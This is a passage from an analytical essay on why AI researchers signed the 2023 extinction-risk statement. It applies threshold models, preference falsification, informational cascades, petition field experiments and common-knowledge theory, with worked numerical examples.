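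The formula also assumes that the whole cost shrinks as more people speak. Ridicule probably does shrink, because people are reluctant to mock most of their own department. But the cost to a researcher of endorsing a policy she thinks is foolish stays the same however many colleagues join her. If this fixed cost is k, her threshold becomes 1 − (b − k)/c. With b = 2, c = 4 and k = 3, it is 1.25, so she will not sign even if everyone else does. If the organisers delete the policy, k becomes 0 and her threshold drops to 0.5. Short wording may help most by removing such fixed costs, because this can turn people who would never have signed into people who will sign if enough others do.

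People also wait for others for reasons besides safety. *Threshold models of social influence* (2009), a handbook chapter, mentions the desire to affiliate with a cause and the tendency to judge its chances by how many people have joined. If someone waits because she thinks a letter with five names is pointless, making it safer to sign would not change her threshold.

### Ten researchers

Suppose ten researchers will each sign only after a certain number of colleagues have signed, and their thresholds are 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Nobody is willing to go first, so nobody signs. The organisers then shorten the text, and everyone's threshold falls by one, to 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. One researcher now signs alone, and the two who need one other name join her. With three names on the statement, the researchers with thresholds of 2 and 3 sign too, which makes five. The total then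 rises to seven, nine and ten, although nobody has changed their mind about AI.

Ten more cautious researchers have thresholds from 2 to 11. The same reduction lowers these to 1 to 10, and nobody signs. A second reduction of the same size would lower them to 0 to 9, and all ten would sign. Anyone who saw the empty sheet before and after the first reduction might wrongly conclude that the wording made no difference or that none of the ten was worried.

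| Thresholds at the start | Average threshold | Signatures at the start | After a fall of one | After a fall of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.7 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1, 2, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8, 9, 9, 9 | 5.6 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 for all ten | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The average threshold is a poor predictor of how many people will sign. The ten researchers who each need two names are by far the most willing group on average, yet none of them signs after the first reduction, because all ten are then waiting for one person to start. This example shows why it matters that attention moved from the average level of interest in collective behaviour to its distribution, a change that Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models Revised*, credit to Granovetter.

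The group that stops at four signatures is perhaps the most frustrating for an organiser. The fifth researcher is waiting for five names, so a single signature from outside the group would lead the remaining six to sign. Without it, the field looks as if only four people in it are worried.

Making a statement easier to sign helps only if someone is already close to signing first and other people's thresholds are close enough together for each new signature to prompt the next. Shortening a text also has little effect on a group that was ready to sign a longer one, except for any people who objected to a particular clause.

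### Thresholds that nobody can see

There was no record of AI researchers' thresholds in May 2023, and the researchers may not have known their own. Granovetter accepted that thresholds are hard to measure with confidence before people act. They can be inferred afterwards from the order in which people acted, so a researcher who signed fifth is assigned a threshold of 4. But this method, which Granovetter himself called "tautological", fits any result. If the list stops at four names, the remaining researchers must have had higher thresholds, and if everybody signs, they must have had lower ones. The method can also be wrong about individuals, since a researcher who signed late because she was on holiday when the email arrived would be assigned too high a threshold.

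A fairer test would use thresholds from one place to predict behaviour in another. Granovetter describes an attempt by David Dozier, who had records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning between 1964 and 1973. Dozier used 18 of the villages to estimate how a woman's threshold depended on her characteristics, then predicted adoption in the other five. The threshold model did far better than standard statistical methods when his estimates explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse when they explained less. In the cases where it did better, many of the predictions were almost completely accurate. Granovetter warned that some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the women made their decisions, so the results probably overstate the model's accuracy.

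AI researchers read the same papers, go to the same conferences and heard about the 2023 statement on the same day, so the field has nothing like 23 separate villages to compare. The pause letter is a second case, but its text was different and its organisers collected names differently.

A modeller also has to decide who pays attention to whom. According to *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, the theorist assumes this network rather than deriving it from the theory. If every researcher watches Hinton, his signature can set off hundreds of others, but if they mostly watch the people in their own lab, it may have very little effect. Both assumptions are plausible, so a modeller who already knows how many people signed can pick the one that fits that number.

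Evidence could still count against the model, though. Granovetter wrote that it would in effect be false for a group in which most people have thresholds of either 0 or 100 per cent, because they would not be reacting to each other. He used Max Weber's example of people on a street who put up their umbrellas at the same time because it has started to rain. ChatGPT and GPT-4 may have had a similar effect on the signers in the spring of 2023. If most of them had already decided, separately, to say what they thought at the first opportunity, several hundred names would appear together without any cascade.

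Another objection is that opinions may change while the list is growing. The threshold model assumes that people's dispositions stay fixed and only their behaviour changes. Granovetter defended this assumption even for lynch mobs, suggesting that their members arrive already willing to take part if enough others do. He accepted that religious revivals might really convert people, but noted that the converts often seemed predisposed. He also accepted that some events, such as the arrival of a large police force, change thresholds partway through, but argued that the model still holds if thresholds stay fixed long enough for the group to reach an equilibrium.

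This is a reasonable assumption for a riot that lasts an evening, but less so for a scientific field over several months. Bengio and Hinton seem to have changed their minds about the danger, and a colleague who saw their names may have changed her mind too, rather than just feeling safer about signing. In the formula, each signature would then raise other people's b as well as lower their cost. The names could appear in the same order as if the signatories had all been worried from the start. The organisers said they wanted to reveal existing concern, but we can't tell from the order of the signatures whether they revealed it or created it.

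Granovetter also assumed that anyone who would join a small crowd would join a larger one. He noted that restaurants are an exception, because people avoid both empty and packed ones. The assumption may not entirely hold for open letters either. A professor who is pleased to appear among fifty experts may see little point in being the 31,811th name under the pause letter. When many people have such preferences, the number taking part can keep rising and falling, although signers seldom ask organisers to remove their names.

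### Why such shifts come as a surprise

Kuran thought that when people hide their views, they make sudden change possible but also harder to foresee, because their thresholds are invisible. People who hide their views from the government also hide them from the opposition, foreign observers and each other.

Kuran used the Russian and Iranian revolutions to show that even people with excellent information and a great deal at stake can fail to foresee a revolution. Early in 1917, Lenin predicted in a speech in Switzerland that the revolution in Russia would come too late for people his age to see it. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah left Iran, a CIA study concluded that his position was very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest. That December, Khomeini's lieutenants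 were still looking for a country that would take him in when his French visa expired in April.

Kuran thought polls were unlikely to solve the problem, because they take time and money and most of the benefit goes to other people. He did see promise in work at the Allensbach Institute in Germany on measuring the gap between private and public opinion. But opinion surveys don't measure thresholds. If 40 per cent of AI researchers told an anonymous interviewer that they feared extinction, an organiser would still not know whether those researchers needed to see two names or two hundred before signing.

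Kuran proposed a measure of how ready a society is for a sudden shift in support for the opposition. It takes the size of the possible shift, subtracts the jump in expected support needed to start it, and divides the result by the largest shift possible. If support would jump from zero to 100 per cent once people expected it to exceed 20 per cent, the measure is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If they had to expect more than 50 per cent, and support would then settle at 80 per cent, the measure is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. A society that scores 0.8 can look as calm as one that scores 0, since nobody publicly opposes the government in either. Publishing the score might also change it, by encouraging the opposition or alerting the government.

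Afterward, the shift tends to look inevitable. People have good reasons to exaggerate how early they turned against the old order and how much they risked. Kuran argued that historians notice the strikes and grievances that fit the outcome and overlook similar ones that led nowhere. They also expect large events to have large causes, so they underrate the effect of a string of accidents.

The same caution applies to memories of AI research before the 2023 statement. Once researchers could talk openly about the danger, they could easily claim to have worried about it for years. Some of those claims are surely true, but people who had barely thought about the subject would have a motive to make the same claim. Krueger's recollection of Montreal is more useful, partly because it doesn't fit neatly with his own side's story.

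If only forty people had signed, the failure would have looked inevitable too, and commentators could have explained just as confidently that AI researchers had never taken extinction risk seriously.

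## What prominent early signers add

A cascade needs a *seed signer*, someone who signs before there is a list of others to join. Roose reported that the organisers of the 2023 statement first shared the text with a few high-profile experts, including Hinton, and that it then reached several of the major AI labs, where some employees signed.

Hinton was well placed to be a prominent early signer. He had left Google that month, so his signature would not embarrass an employer, and nobody could easily claim that he didn't understand neural networks. Roose did not name the other experts or say when anyone signed. The lab employees may have followed the famous names, or they may have been ready to sign the sentence whoever brought it to them.

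### Cover, information and attention

A famous signer can make it easier for others to say they fear extinction from AI. Anyone who ridicules a doctoral student for this fear is now ridiculing Hinton too, which most people in the field would rather not do. The student can therefore voice a belief she already held with less risk of ridicule.

A signer's name can also be evidence about the risk. A researcher who has never thought much about extinction may reason that Hinton knows more about neural networks than she does and would not have signed without a reason. Her opinion then changes, and so does the satisfaction she would get from speaking.

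Finally, newspapers report on a statement because famous people have signed it, and their readers include researchers who would otherwise never have heard of it.

Different signers are suited to providing cover, evidence and attention. Someone the mockers respect can best provide cover, and someone who knows the subject and has made up their own mind can best provide evidence. A signer can attract attention without either quality. The musician Grimes, who also signed, could interest newspapers even though her signature provided little evidence about neural networks.

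The organisers said that they wanted to help people voice concerns they already had, which is a matter of cover.

### When people treat signatures as evidence

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) analyzes what happens when people learn from each other's decisions. In an *informational cascade*, a person does best to copy the people before her, regardless of her own information. The paper gives the example of a journal referee who knows that two other journals have already rejected a submission. He may reject it too, even though he rather liked it.

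In their basic model, restated in terms of signatures, researchers decide one at a time whether to sign. The risk either deserves a signature or does not, and at the start both are equally likely. Each researcher has private evidence that points the right way with probability *p*, which is greater than one half. She can see what everyone before her decided, but not their evidence.

The first researcher decides whether to sign based on her own evidence. The second can infer that evidence from her choice. If his own evidence agrees with hers, he makes the same choice, and if it disagrees, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. If both sign, the third researcher signs even when her own evidence points against it, because the two signatures outweigh it. The fourth learns nothing from the third's signature, because she would have signed whatever her evidence was. He is in the same position as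 she was, so he signs too, as does everyone after him. If the first two had both declined, everyone after them would have declined as well.

After an even number *n* of people, the chance that no cascade has begun is

(p − p²)^(n/2)

Since p − p² can never be more than a quarter, this chance is below one in a thousand by the tenth person. The chance that a long queue ends up making the right choice is

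p(p + 1) / 2(1 − p + p²)

If each person's evidence is right 75 per cent of the time, their agreement is right about 81 per cent of the time. A thousand people in agreement are therefore only slightly more reliable than one person alone. If all thousand had shown each other their evidence, they would almost certainly have found the right answer.

One better-informed person can make the list even less informative. If he decides first, the second person follows him instead of tossing a coin when their evidence conflicts, and everyone after her does the same, so the list contains only his judgement. Later people would be better off if the first person knew slightly less than they did, because the second person would then rely on her own evidence and the others could learn from her choice. Bikhchandani and colleagues admitted that such complete deference is often unrealistic, and that the first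 person may just have more influence than others.

They advised anyone who wants to change a community's behaviour to persuade its leaders first, and the organisers' order of asking fits this advice. But they thought the opposite order might be better for finding out the truth, because a well-informed person who decides late is more willing to break with a mistaken crowd. By that reasoning, organisers who wanted to learn what AI researchers thought independently should have asked Hinton last.

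The model leaves out several things that mattered in 2023. People in the model see only what others do, whereas Hinton was giving interviews, so a researcher could judge his reasons instead of counting his signature. People in the model also see refusals, but a researcher who is shown five names on a statement can't tell whether the organisers asked five people or fifty.

It is also hard to say who was best informed. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a prize for the same kind of work, and LeCun thought the fears were wrong. If each of them is right three times in four and they reached their views independently, a two-to-one split leaves a 75 per cent chance that the majority is right, the same as if only one of them had given a view. It is doubtful that their views were independent, since Hinton and Bengio seem to have changed their minds at around the same time and had seen the same new systems.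 Knowing how to train a neural network also may not make someone good at forecasting how it will affect humanity.

### Copying is different from coming out

People in an informational cascade are unsure what is true and use other people's choices to decide. Those who had doubts stop acting on them, so the later signatures hide disagreement. In Kuran's model, people already know what they think and use other people's choices to judge whether it is safe to say so, so each person who speaks up reveals a belief they had hidden.

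A young researcher might also sign because agreeing with Hinton looks clever. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention a similar theory by the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, in which a manager tries to look competent by copying an earlier manager's decision. The researcher would care about her reputation, as people do in Kuran's model, but her signature would not reveal a hidden fear.

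The two kinds of cascade should also end differently. Bikhchandani and colleagues argued that conformity based on fear of sanctions becomes sturdier as more people join, but an informational cascade does not, because later arrivals add no evidence. A public announcement can break an informational cascade even if it contains less information than one person's private evidence. They gave a possible example from a village in New Mexico, where 84 growers were offered a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old seed. None of them grew it in 1945 and 60 per cent did in 1947, but only 3 per cent did in 1949, because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse.

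If most signers had been copying Hinton, one good rebuttal from someone they respected might have changed many of their minds. It would have had much less effect on people who had worried for years and had only been waiting for others to speak up too.

### A famous name among ten researchers

Without a seed signer, none of the ten cautious researchers with thresholds from 2 to 11 signs. One ordinary seed signer makes no difference, because even the boldest of the ten needs to see two names. With two seed signers, the researcher with a threshold of 2 signs, which makes three names. The researcher with a threshold of 3 then signs, and so on until all ten have signed.

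A single famous signer can do the same if everybody counts his name double, much as people in Granovetter's crowd gave extra weight to their friends. But one researcher who doesn't can stop the list from growing. Suppose the researcher with a threshold of 5 admires LeCun and counts Hinton's name only once. The first three researchers sign as before. She then counts four names and stays out, so the researcher with a threshold of 6 counts the equivalent of five and stays out too. The list stops at three of the ten researchers.

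| Seed signers | How the ten count them | How many of the ten sign |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary | Once | 0 |
| Two ordinary | Once each | 10 |
| One famous | Double | 10 |
| One famous | Double, except by one researcher who counts him once | 3 |
| One famous | Half | 0 |
| Four famous | Half each | 10 |

A famous name could also count for less than an ordinary one. A doctoral student may reason that Hinton has his prize and needs no job, so signing could still hurt her career even though it didn't hurt his. If all ten researchers think like this and count a famous name as half, the organisers need four famous signers to have the same effect as two ordinary ones. Another doctoral student's name might then reassure them more than Hinton's would, though it would attract fewer reporters.

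### What experiments on early support found

Researchers have tested whether early support attracts more support, though nobody ran an experiment on the 2023 statement itself. In *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics* (2014), van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues helped arbitrarily chosen people on four websites and compared them with similar people who received no help.

The clearest results came from Kickstarter, where people raise money for projects. The researchers took 200 new, unfunded projects and donated to 100 of them at random. Other people then donated to 70 per cent of those 100 projects and to 39 per cent of the rest. On the review site Epinions, reviews that the researchers had rated "very helpful" later received an average of 14.9 positive ratings from other users, compared with 11.4 for the others. Wikipedia editors who received an award from the researchers also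 received more awards from fellow editors over the following month.

Four early donations did not help Kickstarter projects much more than one. *Success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014) describes a second test in which projects received nothing, one donation or four donations of the same size. Later donors supported 32 per cent of the projects that received nothing, 74 per cent of those that received one donation and 87 per cent of those that received four. The difference between one and four was small enough to be chance. If signatures worked in the same way, the first name would matter a great deal and the next three much less.

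Petitions are more like the 2023 statement, and the effect on them was weak. The researchers added a dozen signatures each to 100 of 200 recent petitions on Change.org. Over the next two weeks, those petitions gained an average of 2.32 further signatures, and the other 100 gained an average of 1.74. The difference did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016), in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, tried again with a better design. They wrote 400 petitions about economic inequality, eight for each American state, and had 5, 23, 41 or 59 volunteers sign each one immediately after launch. The volunteers were students and staff at Stony Brook University who really did support the petitions. One enthusiastic stranger signed 321 of the 400, so the researchers also did the analysis without anyone who had signed more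 than one. On that count, petitions that began with 5 signatures attracted an average of 0.47 more, and those that began with 59 attracted 0.81. The effect was real but tiny, at about one extra signature for every 150 at the start.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a long list will grow by itself. It is weaker evidence about seed signers, because every petition started with at least five names, the minimum for appearing on the site's list of recent petitions. The experiment therefore did not compare an empty petition with one that had a single name, the comparison for which the Kickstarter effect was largest. The researchers also expected friends and acquaintances to have more influence than the strangers in their experiment.

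The number of initial signatures doesn't fully explain how much support a petition gets. *A Field-Experimental Study of Emergent Mobilization in Online Collective Action* (2015) describes another experiment on Change.org, in which similar petitions that started with the same number of signatures ended up with extremely different levels of support.

Margetts, John and colleagues (2011), in *Social information and political participation on the internet*, tested whether seeing how many others have signed a petition affects people's willingness to sign it. They paid 668 people to consider six petitions on subjects such as whaling, cluster bombs and climate change. A control group of 173 saw no numbers. The others saw two petitions with fewer than a hundred signatures, two with between a hundred and a million, and two with more than a million. The numbers came from real petitions on the same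 subjects. When people saw that more than a million others had signed, they were willing to sign 66.7 per cent of the time, compared with 61.5 per cent in the control group. Smaller numbers had no statistically significant effect.

Several hundred names would fall into the middle group, which made no clear difference. So if the 2023 statement persuaded people to speak, it was probably mainly because of who had signed, not how many. But the researchers did not test this, since they varied only how many people had signed or how much support a project had, not how eminent the supporters were.

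We also learn little from these results about whether early signers make others less afraid of embarrassment. People in the experiment by Margetts and colleagues decided anonymously, and few people expect ridicule from colleagues for opposing commercial whaling anyway. Where speaking up is embarrassing, the first few names could matter much more than on an ordinary petition, but nobody has measured by how much.

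### Influential people and easily influenced people

Watts and Dodds (2007), in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, questioned whether influential people matter as much as marketers think. They simulated populations of 10,000 people in which each person influenced a few others and changed behaviour once a large enough share of the people around them had done so. They called the 10 per cent who influenced the most people "influentials", then compared the cascades started by influentials with those started by ordinary people.

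Watts and Dodds found that influentials usually had only a modest advantage in starting large cascades. In one case, they influenced about six people each, against an average of three, but the cascades they started were barely larger than anyone else's. A large cascade needed enough people who would change after seeing one neighbour change, and enough links between them to spread it across the population. When both were present, almost anyone could start one. Watts and Dodds concluded that large changes mostly came from easily influenced people influencing each other.

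The same thing happens with the ten researchers. If someone with a threshold of 12 replaces the one with a threshold of 3, Hinton's signature leads only one of them to sign, even though it counts double. An organiser might do better to find another researcher with a threshold of 3 than to spend a month pursuing a second Turing Award winner.

Watts and Dodds also simulated networks in which a few people had far more influence than everyone else, the most influential about 40 times the average. In these, the most influential 10 per cent could start cascades more than ten times as large as average, but only where conditions were barely good enough for a cascade to happen. Those conditions may well describe AI research in early 2023, when some people were worried and few were saying so. Yet cascades spread less well overall in these unequal networks, because the easily influenced people in them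 had fewer others to pass the change on to.

Watts and Dodds also limited their argument to personal influence among friends and colleagues, setting aside public figures such as newspaper columnists and Oprah Winfrey, whose influence travels through the media. The argument therefore covers Hinton's influence on researchers who know and watch him as a colleague, but not his influence through front-page coverage, which could reach thousands of researchers on the same morning.

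### What the company chiefs brought

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were probably the most newsworthy signers, because a warning from them was more surprising than one from a professor. Roose's article opens with "a group of industry leaders" and names Altman, Hassabis and Amodei before Hinton and Bengio. He noted how unusual it was for people to warn about a technology they were racing to build.

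The chiefs could also reassure their own staff in a way that Hinton could not. An engineer at OpenAI might worry that signing would look disloyal, but she would have little reason to once Altman had signed the same sentence. How often this happened is unclear, because Roose did not say whether the chiefs signed before their employees.

Prominent signers also made the statement easier to dismiss. *A.I. Developers Say Their Product Creates a ‘Risk of Extinction’*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, accepted that the researchers and academics were earnest but did not believe executives who called AI a threat to civilisation while "rapidly deploying their latest developments in the field". Fast Company reported that some people doubted the signers' good faith.

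Critics can argue that signing served the chiefs' interests without alleging a conspiracy. A company that says its product might end the world also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which is useful for attracting customers and investors. A rich company can afford lawyers and safety auditors, but a start-up with ten employees may not be able to, so the licences that Altman had supported in the Senate could protect the leading companies. The statement did not commit the chiefs to any action, so they could sign it, receive credit for their candour and go on training the next model. If they believed that their work might kill everyone, critics could reasonably ask why they did not stop. On this view, the professors may have been sincere and still have made the chiefs more credible.

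Supporters replied that most of the signers were academics, who would gain nothing from a licensing system that kept out OpenAI's competitors. This is a good answer to the charge that the whole statement was a marketing exercise. The signers included more than a hundred professors of AI, and Hinton had just given up a job at one of the companies that might have benefited. Academics have interests too, since a field that seems important attracts money and prestige, but an AI professor who wanted more funding could have found a safer way to ask for it than by suggesting that AI might cause human extinction.

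However, the reply does not clear the chief executives. We can't infer Altman's motives from the professors', and people who make the most serious version of the charge already accept that the professors meant what they said.

A self-interested person's signature is poor evidence of the danger, though he can still be right about it. If a chief executive would be equally likely to sign whether or not the risk was real, his signature should not change a reader's mind at all. Hinton's signature is better evidence because he gave something up to speak. A chief executive's warning would be better evidence if he also gave something up, for example by delaying a profitable product.

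The AI company chiefs' names may have encouraged some potential signers and discouraged others. Yudkowsky told Fast Company that the statement was "a tent large enough to include me", and he evidently didn't mind signing alongside Altman. A researcher who studied the harms these companies were already causing might have objected strongly to doing so.

Suppose Hinton has signed and all ten cautious researchers count his name double, which would be enough for all of them to follow. Then a company chief also signs, and the boldest of the ten, who has a threshold of 2, refuses to appear next to him. If the other nine count the chief as one name, they see the equivalent of three names, and all nine sign. If they ignore his name, they see the equivalent of only two. The researcher with a threshold of 3 needed the boldest one's signature, so none of the ten signs.

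## Common knowledge and what a public list of names adds

Threshold models assume that everyone can see how many others have acted, but AI researchers in early 2023 could not. A researcher might have heard over dinner that Hinton was worried without knowing whether the colleague in the next office had heard it too. Even if the colleague had, he might not have known that the researcher had, and so might have kept quiet.

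### Private, mutual and common knowledge

Suppose Hinton has signed a statement. If Ana knows this but doesn't know whether anyone else does, her knowledge is *private*. If Ana and Bo both know it, it is *mutual knowledge* between them, even if each thinks nobody else has heard. It is *common knowledge* only if each also knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

For a fact A and a group of people, the levels are:

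M₁(A): everyone knows A

Mₙ₊₁(A): everyone knows Mₙ(A)

A is common knowledge if Mₙ(A) holds for every n, however large.

Nobody can think through infinitely many levels. The philosopher David Lewis addressed this problem in *Convention* (1969), which contains the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001). He started from a public event, such as an announcement in a room. Everyone there has reason to believe that the announcement took place and that everyone else has reason to believe it too. Everyone can also draw the same conclusion from it and knows that the others reason the same way. All the higher levels then follow logically, whether or not anyone works them out.

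The economist Robert Aumann gave a different definition in 1976, based on the possibilities that each person cannot rule out. Consider three:

1. Hinton did not sign.
2. Hinton signed, and only Ana found out.
3. Hinton signed, and Ana and Bo found out separately.

Ana cannot tell 2 from 3, because she doesn't know whether Bo has heard. Bo cannot tell 1 from 2, because he hears nothing in either. Suppose 3 is true, so both know that Hinton signed. Ana still thinks 2 might be true, and if it were, Bo would think 1 might be true. For Aumann, a fact is common knowledge only if it holds in every possibility that such a chain can reach. This chain reaches 1, where Hinton did not sign, so his signature is not common knowledge. If Hinton had told Ana and Bo together, neither could have confused that with 1, 2 or 3, so no chain would have led to 1.

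An announcement can change what people do even if it tells them nothing new. At a picnic, Cathy and Mark both have barbecue sauce on their faces. Everyone can see every face except their own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until all the messy people have wiped their faces. Nobody moves at the first ring, but Cathy and Mark both reach for a napkin at the second.

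Before the cook speaks, Cathy can see Mark's face, so she already knows that somebody is messy. But she does not know that Mark knows it, because if her own face is clean, he sees no sauce. Once the cook has spoken, Mark would know at the first ring that his own face was messy if he saw no sauce on anyone else's. He stays still, so Cathy realises that he must see sauce on hers. Mark reasons the same way about Cathy. With ten messy diners, nobody moves for nine rings, and all ten reach for napkins at the tenth.

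The puzzle works only if the cook is telling the truth and the diners can rely on that, an assumption the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* makes explicit. A list of signatures has the same weakness if readers suspect that some of the names are fake.

### Seeing that other people see

In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe argued that publicity matters because each person sees that others are seeing the same thing. He used the argument to explain public ceremonies and television advertising. Some products, such as a new type of computer, are worth buying only if many other people buy them. Their makers have good reason to advertise during the Super Bowl, because viewers know that millions of others are watching too. A commercial shown on small channels over several months could reach as many people, but they would not know how many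 others had seen it.

De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, give an example of the opposite case. Every resident of an apartment building watches an act of vandalism in the courtyard through a crack in the curtains, but none of them knows that the others have seen it.

Chwe had already shown in a mathematical model that who has talked to whom can matter as much as how many people are ready to act. Ana, Bo, Carla and Dev will each say publicly that they fear extinction from AI only if at least two of the others do. Ana and Carla have each talked frankly with Bo and Dev, but Ana and Carla haven't talked to each other, and neither have Bo and Dev.

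Ana therefore knows that she, Bo and Dev are all willing, which would be enough, but she still keeps quiet. She has never discussed the subject with Carla, who might be unwilling. Bo would then need both Ana and Dev, but he has never discussed it with Dev, so Ana can't count on Bo to speak. She can't count on Dev either, for the same reason. The other three reason in the same way, and all four stay silent.

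Suppose instead that Ana, Bo and Carla have all talked to each other and Dev has talked only to Carla. There have still been four conversations, but now Ana, Bo and Carla can speak, because each knows that the other two are willing and knows that they know it. Dev still stays silent because he knows only that Carla is willing.

Close friends tend to form such trios quickly, and Chwe found that strong ties work better when people need only a few others to join them. He found that ties between acquaintances work better when people need many others, because those ties reach further. Six people in a laboratory who have all admitted their worries to each other could speak up together if six were enough for each of them. But if each wanted to see fifty names from across the field first, talking among themselves would not be enough. A published list reaches the whole field, and its readers know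 that it does.

### How sure a speaker has to be

Chwe assumed that when several outcomes are possible, people will settle on the one in which most of them act. This is a strong assumption, because Ana could know that Bo is worried and still doubt that he will say so. A two-player game illustrates the problem. If both speak, each gains *a*. If only one speaks, that person loses *c* and the other gets nothing. If both stay silent, neither gains or loses.

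| | Bo speaks | Bo stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana speaks** | Ana a, Bo a | Ana −c, Bo 0 |
| **Ana stays silent** | Ana 0, Bo −c | Ana 0, Bo 0 |

If Ana thinks Bo will speak with probability p, she expects to get pa − (1 − p)c from speaking. Speaking pays if this is at least 0, which means

p ≥ c/(a + c)

With a = 1 and c = 4, she must be at least 80 per cent sure that Bo will speak too. If c falls to 1, she needs to be only 50 per cent sure. So if shorter wording makes speaking alone less damaging for her, she needs less assurance that Bo will join her.

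It does not give her that assurance. As long as c is above 0, silence remains a stable outcome, because neither would want to speak if they were sure the other would not. This is true even if it is common knowledge that both are worried and would be better off if they both spoke. They also need to expect each other to speak.

The people on a published list have already spoken, so a reader does not have to guess whether they will. If neither Ana nor Bo has signed, Ana can read the list and still be unsure what Bo will do. Seeing Hinton's name might make Bo bolder, but Ana can count on this only if she thinks he has seen it.

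### The electronic mail game

Ana could write to Bo to make sure. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) constructs a case in which people cannot solve the problem by exchanging private messages, no matter how many they send.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, two friends, Lizzi and Joanna, want to have dinner where their favourite chef, Aldo, is cooking. His restaurant has two branches, A and B. Each friend gets a payoff of 2 if they meet at the branch where he is working. Anyone who goes to B while her friend is at A pays an exorbitant parking fee and gets −4. All other payoffs are 0. On any given day, Aldo is at A with probability 0.51, and only Lizzi finds out where he is.

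If he is at B, Lizzi emails Joanna. Joanna's computer automatically confirms receipt, Lizzi's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small probability ε of being lost, so the exchange eventually stops.

If Joanna has received nothing, Aldo is probably at A, so she goes there. Now suppose Lizzi has sent her email and received no confirmation. Either her email or Joanna's reply was lost. Joanna could reply only if the email arrived, so the email is slightly more likely to be the lost message, with probability 1/(2 − ε). If it was lost, Joanna has gone to A. If Lizzi went to B, she would therefore have more than an even chance of losing 4 and less than an even chance of gaining 2, so she goes to A.

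Joanna faces the same problem if she has received the email but no answer to her confirmation. Her confirmation is more likely to have been lost than Lizzi's answer to it, and if it was lost, Lizzi has gone to A. So Joanna goes to A as well. The same reasoning applies however many messages they exchange, so two perfectly rational friends will go to A even though both know that Aldo is at the other branch.

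Rubinstein rightly thought that this clashed with how we would expect people to behave, since most people would get in the car after two or three confirmations. But according to the abstract of *Faulty Communication*, a later paper on the game, the problem persists when more than two people meet publicly but never all together. AI researchers are in a similar position, since they meet at conferences and in laboratories but never all in one place.

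### Sure enough

Most people don't need certainty before they act. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) replaces knowledge with belief of probability at least p. A fact is *common p-belief* if each person thinks it at least p likely, also thinks it at least p likely that everyone does, and so on without end. When p is 1, this is essentially common knowledge.

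They also found a way to check for common p-belief without going through every level. An event is *p-evident* if, whenever it happens, everyone assigns a probability of at least p to its having happened. A fact is common p-belief if a p-evident event has happened and, whenever that event happens, everyone assigns the fact a probability of at least p.

A newspaper story can meet this standard more easily than a chain of emails. Suppose Ana and Bo each have an independent 90 per cent chance of seeing a front-page story about the statement, and each will speak after seeing it if the other is likely enough to do the same. If both see it, each is 90 per cent sure that the other has too. With c = 4, each needs to be only 80 per cent sure, so both can speak. If the story is less prominent and each has only a 70 per cent chance of seeing it, they can't both speak unless shorter wording has reduced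 c to 1, which lowers the required confidence to 50 per cent. The organisers could therefore make up for some lack of publicity with easier wording, or for harder wording with more publicity.

In the electronic mail game, a player waiting for confirmation is always less than 50 per cent sure that her last message arrived. The fact that Aldo is at B can therefore never become common p-belief for any p of 0.5 or more.

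A whole field is harder to reach than one colleague. If ten colleagues each have a 90 per cent chance of seeing the story, the chance that all ten see it is only about 35 per cent. In the same way, someone can be fairly sure of each of two things and much less sure of both. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) shows how much this difference can matter. Because of it, Ana might think it likely that Bo thinks it likely that she thinks it likely, and so on at every level, without the fact being common p-belief. But Ana does not need every colleague to have seen the story before she mentions the subject at lunch. If she has a hundred colleagues, she can be more than 99 per cent sure that at least 80 have seen it, which is probably enough.

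### What the experiments tested

People seem to treat public announcements differently from private messages. Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) tested this in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, using four experiments with 1,033 people in total, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Participants played a baker deciding whether to make hot dog buns, which were worth making only if the butcher made hot dogs the same day. One group learned the day's price from a messenger and did not know whether the butcher had heard it. Two other groups also learned something about what the butcher knew, one more than the other. The last group learned that a loudspeaker had announced the price to everybody.

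According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, only about 10 per cent of the bakers with private knowledge took the risk, compared with just under half at the two intermediate levels. De Freitas and colleagues note in their summary of this research that people were far more likely to coordinate after a public announcement than after messages that gave them only a few levels of knowledge.

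This is a real test of common knowledge because the experimenters compared it with the levels just below it, but it is a less complete test of how people reason. De Freitas and colleagues point out that a public signal might prompt people to coordinate without thinking about each other's beliefs, just as corals use the full moon to time the release of their eggs and sperm. They therefore asked people directly what the characters in a story would know. In one version, Edward and Sally are talking in their shared garden when a car crashes in front of them. In another, Sally's roommate calls to tell her that the car crashed and that Edward saw it, but Edward doesn't know about the call.

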